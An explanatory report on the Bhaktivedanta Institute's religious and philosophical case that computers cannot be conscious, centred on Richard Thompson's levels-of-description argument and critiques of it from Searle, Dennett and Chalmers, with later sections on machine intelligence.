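# The Bhaktivedanta Institute's argument that machines cannot be conscious

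## What is the Bhaktivedanta Institute, and what does its tradition say the self is?

Members of the Bhaktivedanta Institute, the science institute of the Hare Krishna movement, argue that consciousness belongs to a non-material self and that no arrangement of matter produces it. They hold that a computer may calculate, converse and solve problems, but that neither its program nor its circuits make it conscious.

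In this report, consciousness means subjective experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain, as distinct from behaviour that reports it. A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada (1896–1977) founded the movement, formally the International Society for Krishna Consciousness (ISKCON), in 1966, a year after he arrived in the United States. ISKCON belongs to Gaudiya Vaishnavism, the Bengali tradition of devotion to Krishna that goes back to Chaitanya (1486–1533). Its members regard Krishna as the supreme God and chant his names as their main practice. Their account of the self comes largely from the *Bhagavad-gita*, a dialogue between Krishna and the warrior Arjuna, which Prabhupada translated into English with his own commentary.

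### Founding

According to Brahmatirtha das, in *The Legacy of the Bhaktivedanta Institute*, Prabhupada said in 1974 that he wanted a research institute to present Krishna consciousness to intellectuals. The next year he asked a disciple, Thoudam D. Singh, to set one up in the United States. Singh came from Manipur in north-east India and had just completed a doctorate in chemistry at the University of California, Irvine. In December 1975 he sent Prabhupada a statement of aims, in which the Bhaktivedanta Institute (1975) complained that universities had hundreds of departments but practically none for the "science of atma". Atma, also called jiva, is the individual self or soul. Prabhupada approved the statement in January 1976.

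Five disciples formed the Bhaktivedanta Institute (1976) by signing its charter on 10 December 1976: Singh, who became director, Richard L. Thompson, Michael Marchetti, William H. Deadwyler and Robert Corens. All but Corens had doctorates. They made themselves a board of trustees under Prabhupada's direction and with his approval.

The Institute's legal body dates from 1976, but some branches give an earlier date. One of them writes in the Bhaktivedanta Institute's *Founder Acharya* that Prabhupada formed the Institute in 1974. These branches probably count from his stated wish and from his choice of Singh as director, which some accounts also put in that year.

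In letters collected in Vaniquotes' *Bhaktivedanta Institute (Letters)*, Prabhupada told Singh in September 1975 that the Institute would give formal education and degrees to people who had not entered the temples, but that it must teach the same subject matter as the temples. In April 1977 he called its team of scientists "our most important preaching arm". The mission statement of the Bhaktivedanta Institute (1977) instead describes the Vedic teaching (the members' name for the teaching of the Hindu scriptures they follow) as "scientific in the strict sense of the term". It says that some of the teaching's claims bear on what people should expect to observe, though many looked hard to test. Both descriptions of the Institute's work are accurate but incomplete. Its members had their conclusion before they had their arguments, so the arguments need close examination, but we shouldn't assume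 they fail.

Most of those arguments came from Thompson. Born in Binghamton, New York, in 1947, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cornell in 1974, and that year Prabhupada initiated him under the name Sadaputa Dasa. His research was in statistical mechanics, probability theory and mathematical biology. He and Narendra Goel published computer simulations of how a virus assembles itself and contributed to the proceedings of the 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. His book *Mechanistic and Nonmechanistic Science* (1981) contains the Institute's fullest argument about consciousness. Outside the movement he is better known for *Forbidden Archeology* (1993), written with Michael Cremo, which attacks the accepted account of human origins. He died in Gainesville, Florida, in 2008.

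### "Life Comes from Life"

The Institute held its first international conference, "Life Comes from Life", in Vrindavan, India, in October 1977, a month before Prabhupada died. Nartaka Gopala dasi (2022) reports in *Global Bhaktivedanta Institute Seminar* that, as Brahmatirtha remembered it, the members filed into Prabhupada's room and bowed, and he laughed and reminded them, "I told you over and over that I am not this body." That year the Institute also began a monograph series. The first three titles were *What is Matter and What is Life?*, *Demonstration by Information Theory that Life Cannot Arise from Matter* and *Consciousness and the Laws of Nature*. Two of the three concern the origin of life, and the early Institute spent much of its effort on that subject and on opposing evolution.

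Prabhupada's book *Life Comes from Life*, which shares the conference's name, may not be a reliable record of what he said. Its foreword, posted online in 2011, traces the contents to taped conversations on morning walks in 1973. Disciples transcribed the talks, translated them into German and published the German version first. The English edition of 1979 was translated back from the German, with liberties taken at each stage. In a talk preserved in Vaniquotes' *The spirit soul is the basis*, Prabhupada mentions the German version as a pamphlet already in print and has to ask a disciple for its German title. He may never have read the finished text. Benjamin Zeller, a scholar of new religions, judged the book extremely unreliable as a guide to what Prabhupada contributed to the original conversations.

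Stewart Kreitzer, a college teacher in Florida and a devotee, compared the book with the recordings. One chapter, from a conversation on 19 April 1973, ends with Prabhupada comparing scientists to frogs whose croaking attracts the snake. The tape continues for six more minutes, in which Prabhupada says that he does not object to the pursuit of scientific knowledge, but to scientists who defy the authority of God. Kreitzer concluded that Prabhupada was criticizing atheism presented as science, more than research or its methods.

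That reading is probably right about the tapes, but Prabhupada was harsh in his letters too, which no editor had altered. According to Vaniquotes, he wrote to Singh in January 1976 that, by the standard of scripture, scientists and other so-called authorities "are all asses and cows". He did not object to chemistry itself, but he thought a chemist who explained life by chemicals was cheating.

### Conferences, degrees and branches

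By 1990 the Institute was addressing a much wider public. On 17 and 18 February of that year it held a conference in San Francisco on the study of consciousness within science. The Institute's programme, *First International Conference for the Study of Consciousness within Science*, lists a talk titled "What is Wrong with the Philosophy of Mind?" by John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding. It also lists the physicist Henry Stapp, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram and the Nobel laureates John Eccles and George Wald. Thompson spoke on mind-brain interaction and his colleague Ravi Gomatam on mind and symbol processing.

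An outside report, Hinduism Today's *Mystery of Mind, Brain and World Sought by Scientists*, describes a packed hall of about 400 people, while the Institute's own figures are 490 or over 500. The magazine's reporter counted two Nobel laureates among the speakers. The Institute claims a third, Roger Sperry, whom the programme lists without a talk title.

The speakers did not come to endorse the Institute's view. Eccles came closest to it, telling the audience that the brain only processes information and passes it to the mind. Searle also wanted science to study consciousness again, but as something the brain does. Asked about survival after death, he replied that consciousness was about as likely to outlive the brain as the digestion of pizza and beer was to outlive the stomach. The Institute kept inviting him. The Bhaktivedanta Institute's *List of Speakers* for the Bay Area colloquium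 that grew out of the conference includes him on an October 1993 panel about his own book, with Paul Churchland, a leading materialist.

In January 1997 the first students entered a master's programme in consciousness studies in Mumbai, which the Bhaktivedanta Institute ran with the Birla Institute of Technology and Science at Pilani (BITS Pilani), a well-regarded Indian technical university. The Institute's *History* describes it as the first full programme of its kind in the world, to the best of its staff's knowledge. Just over thirty people graduated in twenty years. In October 2015 the university renamed the degree from Master of Science to Master of Philosophy, according to the Institute. Two years later India's University Grants Commission withdrew its support for master's degrees taught off campus, so the Institute suspended the course; its account mentions no judgement on the course's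 content. The Mumbai branch says that its doctoral programme with BITS Pilani continues.

Several separate organizations now use the name or a version of it. Gomatam directs the one in Mumbai, and Singh's successors run another from Kolkata and other cities. Its *About Us* page lists congresses on science and religion, published dialogues with Nobel laureates, and schools with more than 5,000 students. Marchetti, now Bhakti Madhava Puri Maharaja, has his own institute in Princeton, New Jersey, and there is a Russian branch. Brahmatirtha directs the Bhaktivedanta Institute for Higher Studies (BIHS) in Gainesville.

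The institute's members have the scripture in common, but an argument by one is not necessarily the position of the rest. In BIHS's *About Us*, the Gainesville staff ask whether the universe might itself be "a deeply relational and conscious entity", whereas the founders drew a sharp line between dead matter and living selves. The case against conscious computers is mainly Thompson's, and Gomatam has his own theory of matter and mind.

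### Matter, self and Supersoul

The founders' distinction between matter and the self rests on two verses of the *Gita*. In *Bg. 7.4*, on Vedabase (an online library of Prabhupada's books), Krishna lists eight material energies: earth, water, fire, air, ether, mind, intelligence and false ego. The first five are gross matter. The other three make up the subtle body, a finer kind of matter that accompanies the self. False ego is the mistaken sense of "I" and "mine" that leads a self to take itself for its body. In *Bg. 7.5*, also on Vedabase, Krishna describes a second, superior energy, which consists of the living beings who make use of the first. Prabhupada's commentary explicitly places the subtle elements, including mind, in the inferior, material energy.

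The tradition counts much of what English speakers call the mind as matter, and the self as the one who is aware. Descartes, by contrast, assigned thinking to the soul and counted only what extends in space as matter.

Krishna says in *Bg 2.24* that nothing can break, burn or dissolve this self. Prabhupada calls it atomic, a particle that stays the same forever, and it therefore has no parts that could separate. Its sign is consciousness. In his commentary on verse 2.17, in Vedabase's *Bg. 2.17*, he points out that everyone feels the pains and pleasures of their own body but not those of anyone else's. In his translation of verse 13.34, the self lights the whole body "by consciousness", as one sun lights the whole world. Prabhupada added the words "by consciousness"; in the word-for-word gloss in Vedabase's *Bg. 13.34*, the soul illuminates the body, but there is no term for consciousness.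 His reading is natural, but it means that the sentence that matters most to the debate about machines is commentary, not scripture.

The same commentary argues that consciousness is not a product of combinations of matter, because it is present all over the body while the soul is there and absent once the soul has left. This observation alone does not favor the soul over the brain as the source of consciousness, since someone who thinks the brain generates consciousness also expects it to stop at death, as Searle did in his pizza example.

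Krishna calls the body a *yantra*, or machine. In Vedabase's *Bg. 18.61*, living beings sit "as on a machine, made of the material energy", while the Lord in the heart directs their wanderings. Prabhupada uses cars as a modern example, since the same driver goes faster in a faster car. In a June 1974 conversation, Vedabase's *Room Conversation with Professor Durckheim, Dr. P. J. Saher and Professor Porsch*, he told his visitors that the body is always dead, a big machine that responds only while the active principle is inside it. He had just recalled believing as a child that a man inside the gramophone was speaking. He called that idea childish, then recommended the same inference for the human body. The example is awkward for his argument because a gramophone produces speech with nobody inside it.

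In his 1990 talk, Gomatam used an older analogy than Prabhupada's car. Hinduism Today reports that he quoted the *Katha Upanishad*, which compares the senses to horses pulling a chariot. Intelligence drives, using the mind to guide them, and the self rides as a passenger. Prabhupada's self drives the car, whereas the passenger in the chariot leaves the steering to intelligence, a material faculty.

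In this tradition, the self does not move the body unaided. Each body contains a second conscious being, the Supersoul (Paramatma), who is God present in the heart. Each self is aware of one body, while the Supersoul is aware of all of them. In the Bhagavad-gita, Krishna describes the Supersoul as the "overseer and permitter" (13.23, Vedabase translation) and as the source of memory, knowledge and forgetting (15.15). Together, the verses describe roughly this sequence: a self desires something, the Supersoul permits it, and material nature, under his direction, supplies a suitable body and carries out the act. Philosophers have long asked dualists how an immaterial mind could move a material limb. The tradition answers that God connects them, which resolves the puzzle for people who already believe in God but gives little help to others.

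Verse 3.42 of the *Gita*, in the translation on Vedabase, ranks the senses above dull matter, the mind above the senses, intelligence above the mind, and the soul above intelligence. If intelligence is a material energy, then an intelligent device made of matter does not contradict the *Gita*, and its intelligence is not evidence that a self is present. A self in a body with very little intelligence is still conscious, like the driver of the slow car. How intelligent a machine is therefore does not settle whether it is conscious.

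Prabhupada's commentary makes this a little less clear. On verse 7.5 he writes that the embodied self forgets its "real spiritual mind and intelligence", so the self seems to have faculties of its own besides the material ones. He adds that the material world cannot act unless the superior energy moves it. A reader could take that to mean that no machine does anything intelligent without a conscious being involved, even if only its builder.

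In this doctrine, a human body is already a machine with a self in it, and the Supersoul decides which selves get which bodies. These verses leave open the possibility that he could put a self in a computer, though engineers could not create a self by building the computer well enough.

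## Why did Richard Thompson conclude that computers are not conscious?

Thompson made his case three times in about four years. He first presented it in *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, a slideshow from about 1977–78, in which he showed the chess champion of Scotland playing against a computer and asked whether such a machine could ever feel anything. In October 1980 he published a fuller version, *The Computerized Mr. Jones*, in the movement's magazine under his initiated name, Sadaputa Dasa. It opens with a science-fiction story in which technicians scan a dying man's brain, turn the scan into a program and run it, and the computer rejoices that it has escaped death.

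The third version is in his book, *Mechanistic and Nonmechanistic Science* (1981). The first four of its nine chapters concern consciousness, but only the second, "Thinking Machines and Psychophysical Parallelism", is about computers. That chapter probably makes the same argument as the magazine article, because the radio host Bob Hieronimus summarized it to Thompson in almost the article's own words in an interview (Hieronimus and Thompson, 1996).

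### The square root of 9

Thompson starts by describing what a computer does. Its memory is like a row of numbered boxes, each holding a number. Its processor carries out one simple instruction at a time, such as copying a number from one box to another or adding 1. The sample program in the 1980 article has thirteen instructions and uses five boxes. Anyone who writes 9 in the first box and follows the instructions with a pencil will get 3 in the second.

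Thompson describes this program at four levels. At the top, it finds a square root. One level down, it squares numbers and makes comparisons. Below that, it squares a number by repeated addition, so 3 squared is 3 + 3 + 3. At the bottom, it adds by repeatedly adding 1, so it squares 3 by adding 1 nine times.

Thompson argues that the machine performs only the lowest-level operations. In the slideshow, he calls the higher levels "abstractions existing in our own minds". He then breaks the lowest-level operations down further, saying that adding two binary digits is a name for a combination of logical operations, which are names for electrical operations, which are patterns in the flow of electrons. By 1980 he was saying explicitly that even "increment" is only a symbol for something the circuits do.

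Researchers in artificial intelligence, as Thompson understood them, expected a conscious program to have the same structure with many more levels. Above the arithmetic would be symbols for the elements of thoughts and feelings, with a self at the top. Consciousness would be associated with the upper levels, and engineers could rewrite the lower ones without affecting it, just as the sample program would still find square roots if it squared numbers differently. This is a form of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organized rather than what it is made of.

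Thompson's objection to it comes to this:

1. Experience is real. Each of us knows our own directly, and it is reasonable to suppose that other people, who are like us, have it too.
2. In a running computer, only the lowest-level physical events are real. The higher levels are abstract descriptions of those events.
3. If a computer had experiences, they would correspond to the higher levels, where words like "thought" and "feeling" apply, and not to any single instruction or voltage.
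4. Something real cannot correspond to an abstraction unless some further thing in nature reads the abstract pattern in the physical events and connects it with experience.
5. Science knows of no such reader, and no mechanistic addition to science could supply one.
6. So a computer could be conscious only through a non-mechanistic principle that science does not yet know.

Thompson says the reader must be discriminating enough to recognize highly abstract patterns in arrangements of matter. In his view, it must also link those patterns to consciousness and change what the subject experiences as the patterns change.

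Thompson compares a computer to a novel. A reader becomes aware of the plot, but the book contains only ink and paper, as anyone can confirm by opening a book in a language they don't know. Nobody supposes that the book is conscious of its story. He argues that, similarly, if awareness accompanies the patterns in a machine, some conscious being must be reading them.

In the slideshow, he argues for this reader by ruling out two other accounts of mind and matter. Behaviourism, as he describes it, denies that experience exists or calls talk of it meaningless, so he rejects it at once. Parallelism treats experience as an aspect or by-product of physical events. He rejects it because it requires experience to correspond to the physical events themselves, whereas under his third premise experience corresponds only to patterns in those events. That leaves interactionism, the view that a non-physical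 mind and a physical body act on each other.

### Why the reader cannot be another machine

Thompson uses Church's thesis to answer any scientist who agrees that something is missing but expects future physics or neuroscience to find it. As he states it, a computer can carry out any scheme of symbol manipulation that we can define precisely. He calls an explanation mechanistic if all its basic terms correspond to numbers or arrangements of numbers. He argues that any such explanation is a system of calculation, so a computer could run it. A mechanistic theory of the reader would then be one more program with levels of its own. Its thoughts and feelings would again be abstractions, and it would need a reader too.

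Thompson therefore concludes that the reader must be something that cannot be broken down into numbers, and he identifies it with the atma. He says the atma has its own senses, mind and intelligence, because a reader without intelligence could not interpret a brain. This view is closer to Prabhupada's remark about a "real spiritual mind and intelligence" than to the *Gita* verse that lists mind and intelligence among the material energies.

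### What he concluded

Thompson's thesis, point 6 of the argument, is that computers cannot be conscious without the intervention of "principles of nature higher than those known to modern science". Points 1 to 5 support this thesis, but they do not establish that no computer is conscious, because they do not show that computers lack readers. Thompson adds that the most reasonable inference is that computers cannot be conscious, though later in the article he says only that this "may indeed be the case".

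He then applies the same reasoning to people. He writes that only physical processes happen in a brain, such as the pumping of sodium ions through cell walls. Thoughts and feelings are high-level descriptions of these processes, so he argues that a brain by itself is no more conscious than a computer. Since we know that people are conscious, a reader of these descriptions must exist in their case. We don't need to assume one for computers, because we don't know that they are conscious.

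In Thompson's view, then, consciousness depends on whether an atma is present, not on whether a body is made of neurons or silicon. He does give one reason for treating people and computers differently. In the slideshow he says that other people resemble us "in origin, and not just in behavior", and a computer does not. That is a fair reason to be less sure that a computer is conscious, but it is not evidence that it has no self. To rule out a self, he needs a doctrine about which bodies selves enter, and the *Gita*'s verses on the Supersoul do not exclude machines.

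### Are the higher levels unreal?

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is false as it stands. Temperature is a measure of the average energy of motion of many molecules. No single molecule of air has a temperature, yet warm air melts ice whether or not anyone measures the air's temperature. Thompson's standard would also rule out things he counts as real. Neurons are patterns of molecules, and computer hardware and ink on paper are patterns of atoms, so none of them would exist if only the lowest level did.

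The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". Roughly, a pattern in data is real if using it gives a shorter description than listing the data piece by piece. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Shapes called gliders travel across the grid, and someone who tracks them can often predict what will happen without working out every cell. Dennett makes a similar point about growth and reproduction in Edge's *The Computational Perspective*, where he says that when trillions of moving parts are put together, new effects appear that people explain best at a higher level. A shorter description can exist even if no one has thought of it, so by this test the levels of the square-root program are not only in our minds.

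David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind, argues in *On implementing a computation* (1994) that a physical system carries out a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Thompson's machine meets this condition. The number in one box helps determine what goes into the next, and if someone had started with 16, the machine would have finished with 4. A novel doesn't meet it, because the ink on page 50 does not cause the ink on page 51. The comparison with a book therefore leaves out causal structure, the feature of a running program that functionalists care about most.

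Thompson could grant all of this and still reply that consciousness differs from temperature. Once physicists know how the molecules of a gas move, nothing about its temperature remains to be explained, but someone could know everything about a machine's causal organization and still wonder whether it feels anything. He had made this point a month earlier in *Searching Past the Mechanics of Perception* (Sadaputa Dasa, 1980), an article that shares its title with the book's first chapter. There he traced a man's sight of a thermometer from the eye to the optic nerve, and then down through brain cells, synapses, proteins and electrons to equations written as ones and zeros. The experience of seeing did not appear at any stage of the description.

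The idea goes back at least to Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined walking into a thinking machine as if into a mill and finding only parts that push one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. Many philosophers outside the Krishna movement still find it persuasive, and it is a better argument than the one about levels. But it does not need the square-root program, and it is not enough to establish Thompson's conclusion. Chalmers also takes the gap between physical description and experience seriously, yet his *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* argues that mentality is "an organizational invariant", meaning that any system with the right causal organization has a mind, whatever its material. Functionalists have to argue for that claim separately, since a pattern can be real without being an experience. But Thompson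 has to show that the claim is false, and calling the patterns abstract does not do so.

### Does Church's thesis rule out a mechanistic reader?

Church's thesis is narrower than Thompson's use of it. It concerns effective methods, which are step-by-step procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Alan Turing's version holds that one of his idealized computers can carry out any such method. It does not follow that a computer can reproduce whatever a physical system does. Pigliucci (2013) quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland's warning that the thesis does not entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. A theory could have only numbers for its basic terms, which would make it mechanistic by Thompson's definition, and still describe a process that no program can calculate.

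This gap weakens the argument only slightly, because Thompson hardly needs the thesis. In a note to the 1980 article, he considers a quantum-mechanical model of a conscious being, in which the basic elements are wave functions and the being's thoughts and feelings lie many levels above them. He concludes that these thoughts would not exist "in any sense" in the system itself, which is the second premise again. He could say the same of a theory that no computer could run, because thoughts would still be high-level patterns of the theory's basic elements. If patterns can be real, neither version of the argument rules out a mechanistic account.

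### Does the reader explain anything?

Thompson raised an objection to his own view in both the slideshow and the article. If a person is conscious because a smaller person inside reads the brain, the smaller person seems to need another reader inside it, and so on without end. Thompson agrees that he is placing a complete conscious being inside the body, but denies that it needs a reader of its own. He says the atma has no parts to read and is conscious by nature, so the regress stops there. In his view, the objection assumes that an explanation of consciousness must be mechanistic, which is what he has been arguing against.

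Treating the atma as basic stops the regress, and every theory takes something as basic. Physicists do not explain an electron's charge by a smaller charge inside it, but they can say exactly what charge does. Thompson gives no rule for which pattern in a brain the atma reads as red and which as pain. He also does not explain how the atma learned to read these patterns, the way a person must learn a language before reading a novel.

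Thompson also moves too quickly from something non-mechanistic to a sentient, intelligent being, which he says his two conditions "actually call for". A law of nature could meet them just as well. Suppose it were a basic law that a certain experience occurs wherever matter is organized in a certain way. This law would connect patterns with experience and change the experience as the patterns changed, without any intelligence to read them, much as gravity depends on how mass is arranged although nobody measures it. The law would be non-mechanistic in Thompson's sense because experience would be one of its basic terms. Chalmers has proposed laws of this kind, and under them a suitably organized computer would be conscious.

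Thompson's best reply is that a self can be studied. He makes it in the book's dialogue on quantum theory, which the movement's magazine, *Back to Godhead*, published in advance as *The Ghost in the Machine*. A sceptical scientist tells Avaroha, who speaks for Thompson, that he is "in effect saying nothing at all". Avaroha answers that the scientist is "partly right", because measurements of matter allow only indirect inferences about consciousness. He says that a real study of consciousness must use the self's own powers of perception, which spiritual practice awakens. Thompson also concedes in the book's introduction, which the bookseller Exotic India Art reproduces, that his criticism of science does not prove that bhakti-yoga is the only alternative. He writes that it makes bhakti-yoga "a reasonable candidate", and that only the practice itself can settle the matter. By his own account,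 then, reasoning about computers cannot establish that the reader is an atma.

### Thompson and Searle

John Searle published the Chinese Room, the best-known argument against thinking computers, in 1980, the same year as Thompson's article. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back good answers. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

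That argument is about understanding, whereas Thompson wrote about experience from the start. Searle later restated the argument's conclusion in terms of consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original thought experiment does not directly support the new version.

The most common answer to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Copeland, discussing a version with many people instead of one, calls it a fallacy to infer that the whole lacks understanding because each part does. Thompson partly anticipates this answer in his article, where he discusses the higher levels before rejecting them, but not in his later summary. In the 1996 interview he compared a computer to a board game in which someone moves pieces by simple rules. He argued that no single move involves consciousness, so a long series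 of moves doesn't either, and any consciousness "has to be imported from somewhere else". This argument commits the fallacy Copeland describes, because a whole can have a property that its parts lack, as water is wet although no single molecule is.

Ten years after the Chinese Room, Searle made an argument much closer to Thompson's. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he describes a computer that multiplies six by eight by repeated addition and adds by manipulating zeros and ones. He says his opponents already admit that the multiplication exists only in an observer's interpretation. He argues that the same is true of the zeros and ones, because a voltage counts as a 1 only when someone treats it as one. Thompson had broken computation down into the same steps in his slideshow more than a decade earlier. Chalmers rejects Searle's version because he holds that whether a system has the right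 causal structure is a matter of fact. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably stop an ordinary wall from counting as a computer, but would still leave computation dependent on an observer.

Thompson and Searle disagree about who the observer is. For Searle, the observer of an ordinary computer is its user. He calls the idea of a second observer inside the brain the homunculus fallacy, after the little man in the head. He thinks the brain doesn't need one because an experience is a concrete biological event, like digestion, rather than a pattern that someone must interpret. When a person sees a car approach, for example, particular processes in nerve cells cause the experience, in his view.

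This is a serious problem for Thompson's extension of the argument to people. He claimed that all modern scientific attempts to understand consciousness rest, directly or indirectly, on comparing the brain to a computer. Searle rejects the comparison and still treats consciousness as part of biology. Thompson would repeat his point from *Searching Past the Mechanics of Perception* that merely asserting that nerve impulses "generate" consciousness explains nothing. Searle does not explain how they do it, and writes only that neurobiological processes sometimes cause consciousness and "that is the end of the story". Both men end with something they cannot explain further, but Searle's account requires only a brain, which everyone agrees exists.

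## Can a machine be intelligent without being conscious?

The Institute's authors agree that machines cannot be conscious but disagree about whether they can be intelligent. In 1980 Thompson, writing as Sadaputa Dasa, granted that a computer might in principle match human behaviour. He was more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a talk at Radhadesh, a Hare Krishna temple in Belgium, where he left consciousness aside and asked whether a computer can have intelligence "as we understand it in human beings". He did not object to defining intelligence as the ability to perform certain operations and concluding that computers have it, but he thought this settled only a question about words.

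### The programmer argument

Thompson argued that a program needs a programmer who has already understood the problem. In his view, when a computer proves Pythagoras' theorem from the axioms of geometry, the mathematician who found a step-by-step method for such proofs has already done the real work. He said the same of machines that learn, because someone has to design the learning procedure. He thought a computer might invent algorithms, but only after a person had invented a "meta-algorithm" for inventing them.

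He accepted that programmers may not know every answer in advance. Someone who programs a computer to print 100 digits of pi may not know the digits but does know how the program produces them. He thought that if a computer discovered a scientific law, its programmer would likewise have understood that the algorithm would lead to it.

Thompson also listed things that computers of the time could not do. They could beat chess masters but not the best players. None could recognize a friend from a glimpse as he came into a room. At MIT, Thompson and his companions once asked researchers who worked on SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving toy blocks in response to typed English commands, whether the same methods would work for curved surfaces. The researchers said they had no idea how to do it. Nobody knew how to store what a five-year-old knows about his mother's kitchen, such as that a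 slice of apple is still apple and a cookie is not a spoon. No computer could learn to speak as a child does, write programs, or tell love from lust.

Thompson answered forecasts that computers would soon do all this with Prabhupada's post-dated cheque argument, that only what people can do now counts. He recalled that Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted more than 20 years earlier that computers would exceed human intelligence within 20 years, and they hadn't. Thompson was right that nobody in 1988 could use a future machine as evidence that people are machines. But the argument gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible, and it fails once someone builds one.

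### What machines have done since

Most of the list is now out of date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Phones recognize their owners' faces, and AI models describe photographs of kitchens, hold conversations and write programs. They can also discuss whether a letter expresses love or lust, though that may not be the discrimination Thompson had in mind.

The way engineers achieved this weakens Thompson's argument more than the achievements themselves do. They trained networks on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing down everything a child knows about a kitchen. The networks consist of simple units joined by connections, and a standard procedure changed the connections a little at a time to reduce the errors. Thompson thought a computer might in principle learn to speak, but he wanted to see someone do it "without understanding the basic principles"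 of how children learn. That is roughly what engineers did, and they understand the training procedure much better than how the finished network produces a sentence.

He had also said that a chess computer only executes strategies that people worked out beforehand. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. It then beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

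A recent result in mathematics is an even clearer counterexample to Thompson's claim that people come up with algorithms and computers can only execute them. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a paper that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted that month. It gives a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

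OpenAI's engineers understood the model's training, but that did not tell them whether its ideas about spanning trees were sound, so people had to check. A defender could compare the engineers to a programmer who understands a program for pi, but that programmer knows why each digit will be correct. A better reply is that language models learn from text that people wrote, so any intelligence they show draws on human intelligence. That is true, and it may matter a good deal to how we explain these models. But the claim that someone must have understood the solution first still fails, because nobody had understood this one.

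None of this refutes the 1980 argument, because none of its premises is about what computers cannot do. Thompson had asked whether a computer that behaved like a person would feel anything, and a new algorithm only extends what a computer can do. In the talk, he said his points about computers were "not at all touching on the whole topic of consciousness".

### Who programs the brain?

Thompson wanted to take the comparison between brains and computers further than AI researchers did. He argued that if the brain is like a computer, and every computer needs a programmer, then something must program the brain.

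He considered two ordinary answers, education and evolution. A programmer works out each step and enters it into a blank machine, whereas a teacher doesn't rewire a child's neurons but explains an idea, which the child somehow understands or doesn't. He also thought education could not explain why John von Neumann and Alan Turing came up with the general-purpose computer when others with a similar education invented nothing. As for evolution, he said that even if human beings did descend from single cells, no one had any idea how random mutation and natural selection could have produced an intelligent brain.

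Thompson proposed that a non-physical entity programs the brain. An audience member asked whether this was the "ghost in the machine", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's mocking name for Descartes' view of the mind, and Thompson cheerfully accepted the label. He compared the brain to an aeroplane's automatic pilot, which can navigate by itself but is there to help the human pilot. In support, he cited medical cases such as epileptics who walk home through traffic during a seizure but cannot hold a conversation. For the devotees in the room, he added that the brain can recite the Hare Krishna mantra while the mind is elsewhere, but that this brings no spiritual progress.

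Ordinary computers perform one step at a time, but he conceded that machines working in parallel could probably reproduce most of visual perception. He even thought that the equivalent of about 100 billion neurons, connected "in the right way", could duplicate "all kinds of different human functions", though he still asked where the right connections would come from.

Trained networks show that the organization needed for language can arise without a mind that worked it out beforehand, which Thompson's inference depended on denying. Engineers usually start with random connection strengths, and a long series of small corrections organizes them. The correcting procedure doesn't understand grammar or apples. This doesn't prove that natural selection organized the human brain, since engineers choose what counts as an error and supply the examples.

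His own proposal also depended on future research. He said that scientists could investigate how a non-physical mind acts on neurons, but admitted that this would be very hard. He also defined "nonphysical" as subtler than ether, which includes mind and intelligence, and the *Gita* counts both as matter. Even a successful argument would therefore establish only the subtle body, not necessarily the conscious self.

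Another ISKCON leader had used a similar argument to argue directly for God's existence. Back to Godhead's *Exposing the Cult of Artificial Intelligence* (1981) records part of a conversation in Milan between an unnamed AI researcher and Bhagavan Goswami, a disciple of Prabhupada who had become a guru himself. The researcher estimated that one or two thousand scientists worked on AI full time. Bhagavan asked whether it was logical that artificial intelligence should need two thousand scientists while natural intelligence, its template, needed none. The number of scientists shows how hard it is for people to build intelligence, but not that anyone built natural intelligence. If every intelligence needs a maker, God's does too, and Bhagavan gave no reason to exempt God. The researcher agreed with nearly everything Bhagavan said, so the exchange hardly tests the argument.

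Bhagavan was less worried about machine intelligence than Thompson was. He allowed that people may build it, though imperfectly, and said that computer circuits and neurons do "basically the same thing". But he thought machines lacked feeling. If someone programs one robot to love another and it embraces the other, he asked, "is there any feeling?" He said much the same of people who live only for sensual enjoyment, whom he also called robots.

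### Gomatam's plastic apple

In Ravi Gomatam's view, thinking, feeling, willing, intelligence and even our present sense of "I" come entirely from matter. Closer To Truth's *Gomatam's GV Vedanta Consciousness*, a summary that he verified in 2023, presents this as the view of the Gaudiya Vaishnava school. According to the Bhaktivedanta Institute's profile of him, Gomatam worked in the computer industry before he took a doctorate in the foundations of quantum mechanics. He worked on crew-scheduling software for Air India and on operating systems and databases for companies such as General Motors and IBM.

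Gomatam uses an apple as an analogy. A painting can have an apple's colour and shape, and a plastic apple can also have its weight and texture, but neither is an apple. In the same way, he argues, matter can take on the traits of consciousness without being conscious. It might think, but it would not know that it was thinking, because only a conscious self can know that. He says people mistake these material traits for their real selves because of an illusion (*maya*) that God imposes on souls in the material world.

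He adds that matter has several levels, each a causal realm of its own. The lower levels do not constitute the higher ones, unlike in physics, where particles make up molecules and molecules make up cells. Closer To Truth traces this idea to a monograph he wrote for the Institute in 1987, which appeared in a collection in 1988 as *Real and Artificial Intelligence*. Its subtitle describes a "hierarchical model" of consciousness, intelligence, mind and body. The idea is hard to reconcile with Thompson's argument about levels of description, in which only the lowest level of a computer was real.

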